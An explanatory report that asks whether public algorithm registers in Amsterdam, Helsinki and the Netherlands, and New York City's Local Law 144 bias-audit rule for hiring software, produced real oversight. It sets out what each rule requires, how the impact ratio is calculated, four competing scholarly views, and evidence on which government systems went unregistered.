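# Did public algorithm registers and local bias-audit laws produce oversight?

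## What the registers and the New York hiring law require

An algorithm register is a public list in which a government body describes the algorithms it uses, from chatbots to software that scores residents for possible rule-breaking. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first two in September 2020, and the Dutch state opened a national one in December 2022. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to employers instead. They may use certain automated tools to screen applicants only if an independent auditor has measured how each sex and race group fares within the past year and a summary of the results is public.

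The registers and the New York law are both disclosure rules. They mainly get organisations to publish information about their systems, and leave most of what happens next to other people. Their supporters hoped for oversight, meaning that someone outside the organisation learns what a system does, can judge it, and can get it corrected or stopped. How reasonable that hope was depends partly on what the rules require, and the New York law requires much less than early news coverage suggested.

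### The city registers

Helsinki and Amsterdam launched their registers together on 28 September 2020. Saidot, a Finnish company that makes transparency tools for public agencies, built both. The joint press release, *Helsinki and Amsterdam first cities in the world to launch open AI register* (City of Helsinki), described them as windows onto the systems the cities use, with a channel for residents' feedback.

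The two registers had only eight entries at launch. TNW (2020) reported that day that Helsinki listed four chatbots and a system that manages the city library's collection. Amsterdam, which called its register a beta version, listed automated parking control, a tool that analyses residents' reports of problems in public space, and an algorithm that calculates how likely it is that someone is illegally renting out a home to holidaymakers. The stakes varied a lot, from a bad library recommendation that can waste a reader's evening to a bad rental score that can put a household under suspicion.

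The fullest account of what an entry should contain comes from people who worked on the project. Haataja, van de Fliert and Rautio (2020), in *Public AI Registers*, proposed a template with these parts:

- **Overview:** what the system is for, who it affects and roughly how it works, in language that a reader with no technical background can follow.
- **Accountability:** the responsible department, a contact person with an email address and phone number, and any outside suppliers.
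- **Datasets:** what data trained the system and what data it processes in use, with the origin of each.
- **Data processing:** the model's architecture and how the city measures its performance. Projects should publish source code where they can, or at least let independent auditors see it.
- **Non-discrimination:** what would count as unfair bias in this setting, how the city tests for it, and whether the people affected had any part in the design.
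- **Human oversight:** how staff can step in, and what training they need to do it well.
- **Risks:** the known risks, the measures against them, and the trade-offs the city accepted.

For systems that strongly affect individuals and run with little human involvement, Haataja and colleagues added an eighth item, an explanation of why the system reached a particular outcome. The city could provide this explanation in the register or in another way.

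A fully completed entry of this kind would give a journalist or a lawyer a lot to work with, but the template was a proposal, and no city department had to fill it in. Haataja, who ran Saidot, told the newsletter The Batch, in *Transparency for Smart Cities*, that agencies were taking part voluntarily, to build and keep citizens' trust. The two cities also defined the scope of their registers differently. Amsterdam covered any software that makes predictions, decisions or recommendations through data analysis, statistics or self-learning. Helsinki also included simpler programs that residents might think of as AI but specialists might not.

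Haataja and colleagues thought a register could not by itself fix harmful algorithms, incomplete datasets or biased developers, and they called the creation of transparent information "only the first step". They also meant registers to be useful to civil servants, not just the public. Many government algorithms had no proper documentation, or only papers that the development team kept to itself. Filling in an entry would make civil servants write down their assumptions, name someone responsible and ask suppliers difficult questions. Haataja and colleagues expected some suppliers to object on intellectual property grounds, and thought cities might have to renegotiate contracts before they could publish in detail.

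### The Dutch national register

The national register grew out of the childcare-benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority for years wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded the money back. A parliamentary inquiry reported on the scandal in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). In a later letter, published by the Eerste Kamer (the Dutch senate), the government called that report an important cause of two motions in the lower house and recalled the money troubles and broken families that resulted from the scandal.

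One of those motions asked for the register. Jesse Klaver, then leader of the green-left party GroenLinks, proposed it on 19 January 2021 with members of several other parties. Klaver, Azarkan and colleagues (2021), in *Motie van het lid Klaver c.s.*, argued that deleting the "nationality" field from a risk model would not remove the danger of discrimination, because a birthplace, a postcode or even an IP address could be used to build a similar profile. Their two main requests were that the government stop using nationality, ethnicity and birthplace as variables in its risk models, profiles and blacklists, and that it set up a register of which algorithms it uses, for what purpose and on which datasets, so that "everyone" could oversee algorithms that might discriminate. The motion left this oversight to the public and put no particular body in charge of reading the entries.

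The register went online on 21 December 2022, according to a letter to parliament that day from Alexandra van Huffelen, state secretary at the interior ministry (BZK), although published accounts differ on whether it opened early or late that year (BZK, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2022). According to an internal note to her from the week before, it had 96 searchable algorithms on 15 December (BZK, *Kamerbrief over het Algoritmeregister*, 2022). Van Huffelen had wanted the register to include nine algorithms that the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines government spending and performance, had already investigated. Some of the bodies concerned complied. Others promised to publish soon, but not before the launch, because they wanted to do it carefully.

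Officials entered the data for the first version by hand, in consultation with the organisations concerned. The fields came from sources including the Court of Audit's assessment framework, various impact-assessment methods and Amsterdam's register. They included an algorithm's purpose and impact, and whether anyone had done a risk analysis before using it. Each public body remained responsible for its own entries, including their quality.

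Publication was voluntary here too. A second motion, from Laurens Dassen of the party Volt, had called for a legal duty to publish. Van Huffelen replied that the government first had to decide which algorithms the duty would cover, that this depended partly on the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, and that the duty would probably not begin before 2024. She also left room for exceptions for criminal investigation, law enforcement, defence and intelligence. The Dutch government's *About the Algorithm Register* describes the duty as still to come. The register has grown anyway. By April 2026 more than 500 organisations had published over 1,300 algorithms, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026), and Amsterdam had merged its own register into the national one on 1 January 2025.

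### What Local Law 144 asks of employers

Unlike the registers, which relied on goodwill, New York's hiring law imposed duties and fines. The New York City Council passed *Local Law 144* (2021) on 10 November 2021, and it became law after the mayor returned it unsigned. It took effect on 1 January 2023, while the agency in charge, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), was still writing the detailed rules. DCWP issued the final rules on 6 April, after two drafts and two public hearings. It also moved the start of enforcement from 15 April to 5 July 2023, as the law firm Proskauer noted in *NYC Set to Enforce Law to Regulate Use of Automated Hiring Tools* (2023).

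**Which tools count.** The law's term is "automated employment decision tool", or AEDT. Three things have to be true of it:

1. It comes out of machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence.
2. It produces a simplified output, such as a score, a classification or a recommendation.
3. The employer uses that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion.

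Spreadsheets, calculators and junk-mail filters fall outside. Most of the weight rests on the word "substantially", which DCWP's rules later narrowed.

Screening counts as an employment decision under DCWP's guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), so a tool that only narrows the first pile of applications can still be an AEDT. A tool that searches a résumé bank for people to approach is exempt because those people have not applied for anything. The job must also be based at an office in the city at least part of the time or, if fully remote, be associated with a New York office. The law also covers employment agencies located in the city.

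An employer in New York City may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The city's rules disqualify anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, anyone who works for the employer or the vendor during the audit, and anyone with a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection keeps no list of approved auditors. A vendor may commission an audit of its own product, and employers may rely on it under certain conditions, but they remain legally responsible.

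The auditor should normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool's use on real candidates. Employers that use the same tool can pool their records, and an employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. If the auditor judges that there are too few records for a statistically significant result, the audit may use test data instead. DCWP set no standard for test data beyond asking for an explanation of where it came from. Auditors may not guess an applicant's race or sex, by software or statistical imputation, so applicants who never stated theirs are counted separately as "unknown". The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

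**The published summary.** Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the latest audit on the employment section of its website, or link to one. The summary has to give:

- the date of the audit and the date on which the employer began using the tool;
- the source of the data, with an explanation;
- the number of people in the unknown category;
- for every group, the number of applicants, the rate at which they advanced or scored well, and the impact ratio explained below.

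The full audit report can stay private.

Employers must tell candidates who live in the city at least ten business days beforehand that an AEDT will assess them, and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. Under DCWP's guidance, an employer can notify job applicants through one general notice on its careers page, which need not mention any particular position. Once that notice has been up for ten business days, the employer can start using the tool on applicants, regardless of when the job was posted. The law also lets candidates request an alternative selection process or an accommodation, though its text does not require the employer to grant an alternative process. If the website does not already give the type and source of the data collected and the employer's retention policy, anyone who asks for this information in writing should receive it within 30 days.

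Under the New York law, the penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and for any other violation on the same day, and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation. On a plain reading of the text, an employer who used one unaudited tool for thirty days would owe up to $500 for the first day and between $14,500 and $43,500 for the other twenty-nine. Missing notices count as separate violations. The city's lawyers can also go to court to have a violation corrected, and the law does not change candidates' own right to sue.

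### The impact ratio, and why no score is a failing one

The core of a bias audit is simple arithmetic. Take a tool that decides which applicants move forward. For each group the auditor works out the selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool advances, and then divides that rate by the rate of the group that did best. The result is the impact ratio. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), a study of the audits that employers published, give an example with 100 men and 100 women:

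| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | 100 |
| Advanced | 50 | 40 |
| Selection rate | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Impact ratio | 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 | 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 |

The group with the highest rate always has a ratio of 1, and every other group's ratio shows how far behind it is. Auditors must calculate the ratios separately for the sexes, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. US employers already use these categories when they report on their workforce to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination.

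Many hiring tools only score candidates, and the recruiter chooses the cut-off. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of all scores in the sample. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 55 of the men and 45 of the women score above the median. The scoring rates are 0.55 and 0.45, so the women's impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.82. This method lets an auditor compare groups without knowing the employer's cut-off, but an employer who interviews only the top few scorers may see quite different gaps from those at the median.

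In American employment practice, the conventional test for a ratio like 0.8 is the four-fifths rule. Under federal guidelines on employee selection, a group whose selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disproportionately disadvantages that group. The women's ratio in the table is exactly at the threshold. If the tool had advanced 39 of them instead of 40, their ratio would have been 0.78, below the threshold. The EEOC itself has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and a ratio on either side of the threshold does not settle whether there was unlawful discrimination.

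New York adopted the calculation but not the threshold. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) described the required figures as consistent with those federal guidelines, but neither the law nor the rules forbid any impact ratio. DCWP states in its guidance that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer whose tool advances women at half the rate of men can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues quote news reports from the summer of 2023 claiming that companies had to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist", but the law contains no such requirement.

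That employer is still subject to federal, state and city laws against discrimination, which apply to hiring by software as they do to hiring by people. DCWP tells employers to consult those laws when deciding what to do about a poor result. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* also links such results to New York State's amended human rights law, under which an employer may have to show that a practice with unequal effects serves a business necessity and that no less discriminatory practice would serve it as well. A published ratio might therefore be used as evidence, but only if a person or an agency brings a case.

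### Four conditions for oversight

A disclosure rule can fail at that last step even when everybody obeys it. Oversight needs a disclosure, a capable reader, an authority able to act on it, and a correction to the system.

Amsterdam's holiday-rental algorithm illustrates the steps that oversight requires. First, the city has to disclose that it scores people for illegal renting, in enough detail to be useful; a line saying that it "uses data to support enforcement" would not be enough. Then someone who can tell whether the scores might be unfair to certain neighbourhoods or kinds of household has to read the entry. This could be a journalist, a researcher, a tenants' lawyer or a patient resident. Their complaint has to reach a body with the power to order a change, perhaps a court, a regulator or the city council. Finally, the city has to fix the algorithm or switch it off. Disclosure does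 not lead to oversight if nobody competent reads it or no authority takes up an expert's criticism. The same process can also start with a leak or a court file instead of a register.

As written, the rules cover these conditions very unevenly. The registers provide for public disclosure. In the Netherlands, the Data Protection Authority coordinates the supervision of algorithms, but a register entry does not by itself trigger an investigation. Local Law 144 goes further in one respect, since DCWP can seek fines from an employer who publishes nothing, but its powers under the law concern missing audits, summaries and notices. An applicant who believes that the tool discriminated against her has to take the claim to the city's Commission on Human Rights under a different law.

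## Four views of what public disclosure achieved

Scholars, campaigners and officials disagree about how much those gaps matter. Some expect publication to let the public check on governments and employers, and to earn trust. Others think it creates an appearance of oversight that replaces the real thing. A third view is that disclosure mainly benefits the organisation that has to write it. A fourth is that disclosure can work, but legislators made these particular rules too weak. These views overlap, and several of the people below hold parts of two.

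### Openness lets the public check, and earns trust

Haataja and colleagues, who proposed the template for the city registers, started from the ordinary democratic rule that a citizen can learn the grounds of an official decision and contest it. They thought the same rule should apply to government algorithms, which they saw as merely automating what officials already did. A city whose software recommended refusing a benefits claim would owe the claimant an explanation, just as a benefits officer would. They also wrote that a government that is not trusted is "not even qualified" to use algorithms and the data it holds about a city.

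Journalists, scientists, politicians and campaigners could use the register to keep algorithms under public control. Haataja and colleagues hoped that cities would eventually list systems before the pilot stage, while a complaint could still change the plan. Every system in the first two registers had already reached at least the pilot stage.

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at the Oxford Internet Institute, welcomed the registers less than a month after they opened. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*, he pointed out that the systems listed were ordinary digital technology for problems such as parking and maintenance reports. Cities already have well-tested ways of governing such services, and he found it refreshing to see AI brought under them after so many codes and declarations of AI ethics. He also thought the model could grow, since a city could add services one by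 one, and other cities could join and share which systems worked and for whom.

Floridi's boldest claim was that the registers improve what officials do whether or not anyone checks them, because "someone may be watching". Such deterrence would explain how a register with few visitors could still do good. But it works only if officials believe someone might read the register and have to list even the systems they would be embarrassed to describe. Neither condition is secure when publication is voluntary. Floridi did not think openness was sufficient for trust. He also wanted feedback to have "real teeth" and residents to help design services before a city decided to deploy them.

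Officials made similar promises. Amsterdam's deputy mayor Touria Meliani spoke of a mission to create as much understanding of algorithms as possible, according to Amsterdam Smart City's *Amsterdam and Helsinki launch AI registers to detail city systems*. The Dutch interior ministry later said the national register was meant to increase trust in government and make government easier to check. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) quotes the ministry's statement that citizens and organisations can control the government better if it shows what it does.

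In New York, supporters placed their hopes in job applicants. New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A* lists council member Laurie Cumbo and 17 colleagues as the bill's sponsors. *New York City Considers Regulating AI Hiring Tools* (Maurer, 2020) reported that an earlier version would have required vendors to supply a bias audit before selling a tool. Siudika (2021), writing for the state bar association, described the bill's aims as reducing systemic inequities and making hiring more inclusive.

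Consumer Reports' *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals* describes how the final law could have achieved this. An applicant sees a notice that the employer uses automated software, opens the audit and judges whether the tool is likely to be biased against her. If enough applicants act on what they read, employers have a reason to choose fairer software. This requires more of the reader than a city register does, because the applicant has to find the audit, understand an impact ratio and be in a position to apply elsewhere.

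### Disclosure takes the place of oversight

Cath and Jansen, who had done fieldwork in the Netherlands, made the sharpest reply to Floridi in *Dutch Comfort* (2021), which examined what the registers left out. The entries covered mostly uncontentious municipal work and omitted welfare and law enforcement, the fields in which researchers most often find algorithmic discrimination. Individual entries also had gaps. Amsterdam's entry on parking control covered the city's scanning vehicles but not the commercial ones on the same streets. Another entry described a system that monitored whether people kept 1.5 metres apart during the pandemic, but left out the police's facial recognition trials in the same places. During 2021 the city removed that entry and one other from the register's homepage, and Cath and Jansen could not establish why.

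Floridi had assumed that cities could easily add more services to their registers, but Cath and Jansen thought politics would keep the most sensitive ones out. Their example was SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud that campaigners had defeated in court. The government had revealed little about how SyRI worked, and Cath and Jansen thought such a system would probably never have appeared in a voluntary register. This is a guess, but a plausible one, since an agency that conceals a system from a court has little reason to disclose it voluntarily to the public.

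Cath and Jansen call the result "ethics theater", after security theater, the visible precautions that make people feel safe but do little to protect them. They argue that a resident who browses the register finds parking and library software and concludes that AI is a harmless utility and that the city is open about using it. Nobody asks whether the city should use such systems at all. Registration also came after deployment, which suited what they call a "just do it" culture in Dutch government, where officials use a system first and ask forgiveness later. And because the city chooses what to publish, a register may widen the gap in knowledge between government and residents.

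They rejected the claim that it is enough for someone to be able to watch. People had been watching Dutch algorithms long before the register existed, usually a few overburdened experts, journalists and campaign groups, and they doubted that its entries would give them what they needed. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) has since made a related argument about Canada's federal register, that a government which decides what to list and how to describe it also limits what the public can hold it to account for.

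Proving the charge of theater requires evidence that somebody relied on a register and asked for less as a result, not just that the register was thin. Cath and Jansen offered little direct evidence of this, and the registers were less than a year old when they wrote. They called the registers "a laudable first step" and said it was too early to assess their positive impact. They also raised a deeper question, whether cities need AI, which evidence about registers cannot settle.

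The worry in New York was that an audit could help a product's reputation. In a November 2020 letter published by BetaNYC (2020), civil rights and labour groups praised the bill's purpose but feared that it "could prove counterproductive". They wanted it to require employers and vendors to measure unequal effects, correct them and consider less discriminatory alternatives. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Letter to Council Member Cumbo on Amending Intro 1894-2020* went further, calling the bill a "rubber stamp" and asking for a moratorium on the tools instead of audits. A critic told Fortune (2021) that the requirements were "very easy to meet", and the magazine noted that the main vendors had voiced little opposition.

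The vendors may have been quiet because they saw an easy way to get a certificate, or only because they believed their tools were fair. Either way, the law let a vendor commission a narrow calculation with no failing score and then advertise the product as audited for bias. Gerchick and colleagues found that vendors and auditors drew sweeping conclusions from weak audits. A weak audit is worse than none if employers accept such claims when they would otherwise have asked hard questions.

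### Writing the disclosure disciplines the organisation

Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, accepts much of this criticism. Drawing on interviews with Dutch public bodies, oversight authorities and watchdogs, she agrees that organisations disclose selectively and that outsiders do not currently find the registers useful. But she calls the registers a "meaningful box-ticking exercise" for the bodies that fill them in.

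The argument is that filling in a register entry makes officials examine their own systems. A civil servant who has to enter a system's legal basis must find out what it is, and may discover that nobody ever established one. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) summarises the finding that registration makes officials reflect on whether a system is justified and how they manage its risks. De Troya and colleagues also think it may prompt an organisation to take stock of its algorithms. Haataja and colleagues had hoped for this from the start. Peljto and colleagues conclude from their review of the European literature that registers work better as tools of internal management than as a means of outside scrutiny.

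Filling in a form can improve a system even if nobody reads the entry, because it may raise a question that the project team had skipped. Nieuwenhuizen calls this a "potential" disciplining effect. In Floridi's account of deterrence, by contrast, officials behave better because a stranger might read the entry, so the effect should fade once they notice that nobody does.

Even if the effect is strong, it isn't oversight, because it stays inside the organisation. A compulsory internal form might achieve the same, unless officials need the prospect of publication to take it seriously. A voluntary register also affects only the organisations that take part, which may be the ones that need it least. And an official can write a tidy entry for a finished system without changing anything.

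Something similar could happen in New York if an employer commissioned an audit, disliked the ratios and dropped the tool. Publicity can also discourage compliance. The Consumer Reports article suggests that lawyers might advise an employer to break the audit law rather than publish evidence that a rejected applicant could use in a discrimination suit.

### Disclosure could work under stronger rules

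Other critics agree that the results were poor but blame the design. They argue that the Dutch did not require disclosure and New York did little checking, so neither case shows that disclosure itself doesn't work.

In *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten*, a report for the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, Bagchi (2025) called for a legal duty to register algorithms with a significant impact. She argued that a voluntary register misleads its readers, because municipalities decide for themselves whether to publish and whether an algorithm counts as high-risk. Breda had registered nothing, although journalists had found it running dragnet searches for fraud in poor neighbourhoods without a legal basis. Bagchi also wanted municipalities to publish their impact assessments, in which they analyse an algorithm's risks beforehand. She was not convinced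 by the objection that this would expose sensitive information, because officials already have to black out such passages for freedom-of-information requests and could do it once, in advance.

She has official support. The Dutch Data Protection Authority called for compulsory registration by government bodies, according to Privacy-Web. Computable reported that a large majority of the lower house had backed a motion to make registration compulsory for new high-risk algorithms in central government. In a May 2025 debate, a member complained that the government had still not carried out the house's request to publish algorithms and automated selection tools (Tweede Kamer, *Bescherming persoonsgegevens en digitale grondrechten*, 2025).

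Gerchick and colleagues proposed that New York instead require employers to file an audit with the enforcement agency before using a tool. The agency would publish all audits in one place and keep the old ones, so that employers could not replace an unfavourable result unnoticed. Auditors would get deeper access to the software and would report how much missing information about applicants' race and sex could change the figures. They could declare that a tool had passed only if it met published criteria, which addresses the concern that weak audits give products undeserved credibility. The agency would also monitor compliance and visibly penalise employers for missing audits.

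Other studies of the law reach similar conclusions. *Null Compliance* (2024), which examined how employers responded, warns legislators about giving regulated firms too much discretion and relying on ordinary users to hold them to account. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, found that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. The researchers whom Consumer Reports describes would apply such laws based on what software does, so a tool that ranks applicants would be covered no matter how much the employer relied on it.

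The weakness of this position is that its holders can blame any failure on a missing clause. It needs a comparison showing that a stricter duty or a more active regulator produced better disclosures and more corrections. Gerchick and colleagues expect that their ten recommendations would probably not be enough even if legislators adopted all of them. The position is also closer than it looks to that of Cath and Jansen, who accept that databases have a place within a political framework that sets firm limits on use. They doubt whether governments would accept compulsion for the systems that matter most.

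### The reply from employers and officials

An employer with no audit on its website may have no tool that the law covers. The researchers who searched for audits explained this possibility more clearly than any employer has. Under the city's rules, as Consumer Reports explains them, software "substantially assists" a decision only if its output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrides a conclusion drawn from other evidence. The law does not cover an employer that gives a video-interview score the same weight as each of two other factors. So a missing audit does not prove a violation, and the researchers could not say how many employers were breaking the law.

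The answer is sound, but it is a better defense of employers than of the law. The absence of a published audit proves neither violation nor compliance, and outsiders cannot see how a recruiter weighs a score. If the answer is true of most employers, the law covers few of the hiring tools that applicants encounter.

Dutch officials had reasons to delay making registration a legal duty. They were waiting for the EU's AI Act, and in written answers in 2023 the government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that the register was still in full development. Privacy-Web reported that a national duty was another two years away. The case for delay has some merit, because a duty with vague boundaries produces uneven lists. Bagchi found that some municipalities register parking control and others leave it out, though nearly all of them use it. But in the same answers, the government admitted that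 it had no overview of how many high-risk algorithms central government used, and said the register should eventually provide one. The government was therefore relying on voluntary entries to find out what a legal duty would need to cover.

### Five questions of fact

Much of this disagreement turns on things that somebody could find out.

1. **How much did organisations disclose?** Broad coverage that included welfare, policing and fraud detection would support Floridi and Haataja and colleagues, and would undercut the charge of selective scope. Sparse or harmless entries would suit both Cath and Jansen and the advocates of stronger rules. To tell those two apart, one would have to see whether a legal duty brings the sensitive systems in. Every system left out also escapes the discipline that Nieuwenhuizen describes. In New York, a count of audits means little without an independent estimate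 of how many tools the law covers.

2. **Was the information good enough to judge a system by?** If a competent outsider could spot a fault from an entry or an audit, the hopes for public scrutiny were reasonable. Vague entries would weaken those hopes, and audits that made doubtful tools look clean would support the charge of theater. Gerchick and colleagues need the faults to be of a kind that better requirements could cure. Thin entries do not refute the argument from discipline, since the thinking may have stayed inside the organisation, but blank fields for legal basis or risk would count against it.

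3. **Who used it?** Regular use by journalists, lawyers or applicants would be the best evidence for the registers' founders and the sponsors of the New York law. An absence of readers would hurt them, and would leave Floridi's deterrence standing only where officials still expected to be read. Nieuwenhuizen's case depends instead on civil servants who changed or dropped a system while describing it. For theater, the telling evidence would be a council, court or employer that cited a register or an audit as a reason to look no further.

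4. **Did authorities act?** Fines and orders that followed from disclosures would show that the existing rules could lead to oversight, against both Cath and Jansen and those who call the rules too weak. Inaction would fit either of those criticisms. The case for stronger rules would then need an example of active enforcement that led to corrections, and it would suffer badly if a well-enforced duty produced more paperwork and no better systems. The argument from discipline predicts some improvement even where no authority acts.

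5. **Did other routes do the work?** If leaks, lawsuits and investigations exposed the worst systems while the registers omitted them, that would favour Cath and Jansen over Floridi. It would also favour the advocates of compulsion, provided that the missing entries would have revealed the fault. If investigators began from a register entry, disclosure deserves part of the credit. Harm in a system that officials had duly registered would count against the argument from discipline. Its best evidence would be systems that an organisation withdrew before they hurt anyone, and those leave few public traces.

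## Which government systems were registered and what the entries say

A register can fail to give outsiders the information they need in three ways. The system may not be listed, the entry form may have no field for the information, such as how to appeal, or the agency may have left that field blank. Announcing how many entries a register holds doesn't fix any of these problems. Unlisted systems call for an outside check of what agencies actually use, missing fields call for a better form, and blank fields call for someone who can send an entry back.

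### Coverage in the Netherlands

The best estimate of coverage comes from *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), a survey by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer). The auditors asked 70 central government bodies to list the AI systems they were using, were testing or had tested in the past five years. All 70 replied and reported a total of 433 systems. Only 22 (5%) were in the national algorithm register.

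In February 2025, senators in the GroenLinks-PvdA group misstated this figure, writing that the auditors had found only 5% of *high-risk* systems in the register. The state secretary's answers about the register, printed in the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2025), did not correct them. The 5% is a share of all the systems the bodies reported, including 141 that had ended and 167 running experiments. Only 120 were in use. Bodies did not have to register all of them, and the deadlines for the riskier ones were still more than a year away. On the most favourable reading of the survey, in which all 22 registered systems were in use, the register held about 18% of the AI that these bodies were using.

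The true share may be lower, because the bodies reported their own systems and the auditors did not check whether the lists were complete. Any system a body forgot to mention is probably missing from the register too. The survey also left out military and national security systems. It counted only software that learns from data, so it does not show how well the register covers algorithms that follow fixed rules, which can also be registered.

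In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) compared national registers with Public Sector Tech Watch, an international collection of government AI projects. They could match only nine of the collection's 168 Dutch systems to entries in the Dutch register. A failed match does not prove that a system is missing from the register, since names and descriptions vary and the collection includes many pilots. But the same method matched 48 of 65 Norwegian systems to Norway's own list, so it can find matches where they exist.

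The Dutch register has grown quickly since the auditors examined it. The interior ministry told parliament that the register held 675 algorithms on 1 January 2025 and 1,000 by that September (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). Das and Guha counted 1,507 records in mid-2026. Amsterdam's entries are now part of the national register, so a little of this growth may be existing entries that moved. Das and Guha's figures exclude separate city registers such as Helsinki's.

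Without a count of all the algorithms that Dutch public bodies use, nobody can tell from this growth what share of them is registered. Nieuwenhuizen found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, says smaller organisations more often lag behind on transparency because they have little spare capacity to manage the technology they use.

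Governments do not necessarily register their most important systems first. Dutch guidance sorts algorithms into three categories. Category A is for AI systems with uses that the EU's AI Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding on benefits. Category B is for "impactful" algorithms, which have direct legal consequences for citizens, and category C is for other algorithms, which agencies do not have to publish. In July 2025 the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (2025) reported on its own entries and those of the asylum ministry. Of the 32 algorithms that the two ministries and their agencies had published, 18 were in category C. They had published only three of their ten high-risk systems and 11 of their 22 impactful algorithms. The ministry explained that the agencies concerned thought the voluntary entries useful for transparency, which may well be true, although these entries are also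 easier to write.

Six of the 32 entries came from the police, who had told the Court of Audit a year earlier that they were using 23 AI systems. Even if all six entries described systems among those 23, about three quarters of the 23 were missing.

### The promise to register every high-risk system

Ministries had promised parliament that they would register at least all their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. The state secretary cited this promise, among other measures, when he decided that September against a legal duty for the time being. According to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Jaarrapportage Bedrijfsvoering Rijk 2025*, an annual report on how central government runs itself, every ministry kept it. The report's figures are less tidy than that. These are the ministries that had high-risk systems to register:

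| Ministries | Awaiting registration, end of 2024 | Registered during 2025 | Awaiting registration, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice and Asylum | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Education | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Economic Affairs, Climate and Agriculture | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 8 | 0 |

At least eight of the fifteen systems are no longer in the backlog but do not appear among the new registrations. The education ministry's backlog fell from six systems to none, yet it registered nothing. The previous year's report listed one high-risk entry for the ministry, which the new report corrects as a mistake. The ministry may have stopped using the six systems, or decided after a closer look that they were not high-risk. The only explanation in the report is a general remark that inventories keep changing. The two missing justice systems may belong to the police, since the justice ministry's letter covered the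 police and the annual report does not.

Excluding the police matters more than the two systems, because the police used the most AI in the Court of Audit's survey, with 23 systems. The annual report also leaves out autonomous agencies, including UWV, which pays unemployment benefits and came second with 10. The ministries kept their promise by their own count, but that count omitted the bodies an outsider would most want to examine.

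Ministries did worse at registering impactful algorithms. The Court of Audit had reported that national policy set the same deadline for impactful AI systems, but at the end of 2025 ministries still had 90 impactful algorithms to register, 62 of them at the finance ministry. The backlog was down from 312 a year earlier, but again some of the fall is hard to explain. The education ministry's backlog shrank from 100 to 10 even though it registered none that year.

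The finance ministry registered 123 impactful algorithms in 2025, after 40 the year before. The tax authority and the benefits office, which were at the centre of the childcare-benefits scandal, belong to this ministry. This is more disclosure than Cath and Jansen's account would suggest, since they expected politics to keep the most sensitive systems out of a voluntary register. It came after parliament passed several motions and ministries had to report their progress every year, which fits the view that pressure leads ministries to disclose more. The figures do not show how many of the new entries describe fraud detection and how many describe routine calculations of what somebody owes.

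Some systems will stay out of public view whatever the deadline. The justice ministry's letter allows for exceptional cases in which an entry could harm a criminal investigation. In those cases, agencies decide what they can share and keep an internal record of the rest. The EU's AI Act also provides for a database of high-risk systems, but Peljto and colleagues point out that the public cannot see the section covering law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. A legal duty to register would therefore not by itself let residents see the systems used in the fields that worried Cath and Jansen most.

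### Missing programmes in New York

New York State published its first inventory of government AI on 30 December 2025. Only 13 of about 100 agencies appeared in it, with 19 programs between them, from Google Translate to companion robots for lonely older people. Zou (2026), in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, compared the list with contract records and earlier publicity and found several well-known programs missing:

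- The Department of Motor Vehicles listed two tools that check documents and translate forms. It did not list the facial recognition software it has used since 2010 to detect fraud.
- The State Police had no entries at all, although contract records show that they use Dataminr, a threat-monitoring service that has drawn criticism for surveillance of protesters. The state's homeland security department uses the same service and did list it.
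- At least seven county social services departments use chatbots to handle calls, including calls about food benefits. None of the chatbots was on the list.

It is hard to tell how many of these omissions broke a rule. Agencies had to report AI that "directly impacts the public", and officials can reasonably disagree about whether that includes a program that sorts cases for an investigator. Agencies could also ask the state to withhold an entry for privacy or safety reasons, and the state has not made clear how many did. One county told Zou that it had not taken part but would next time. Dru Rai, the head of the state's technology office, told a budget hearing that he guessed "the list is smaller than it should be". His office had not independently validated the entries.

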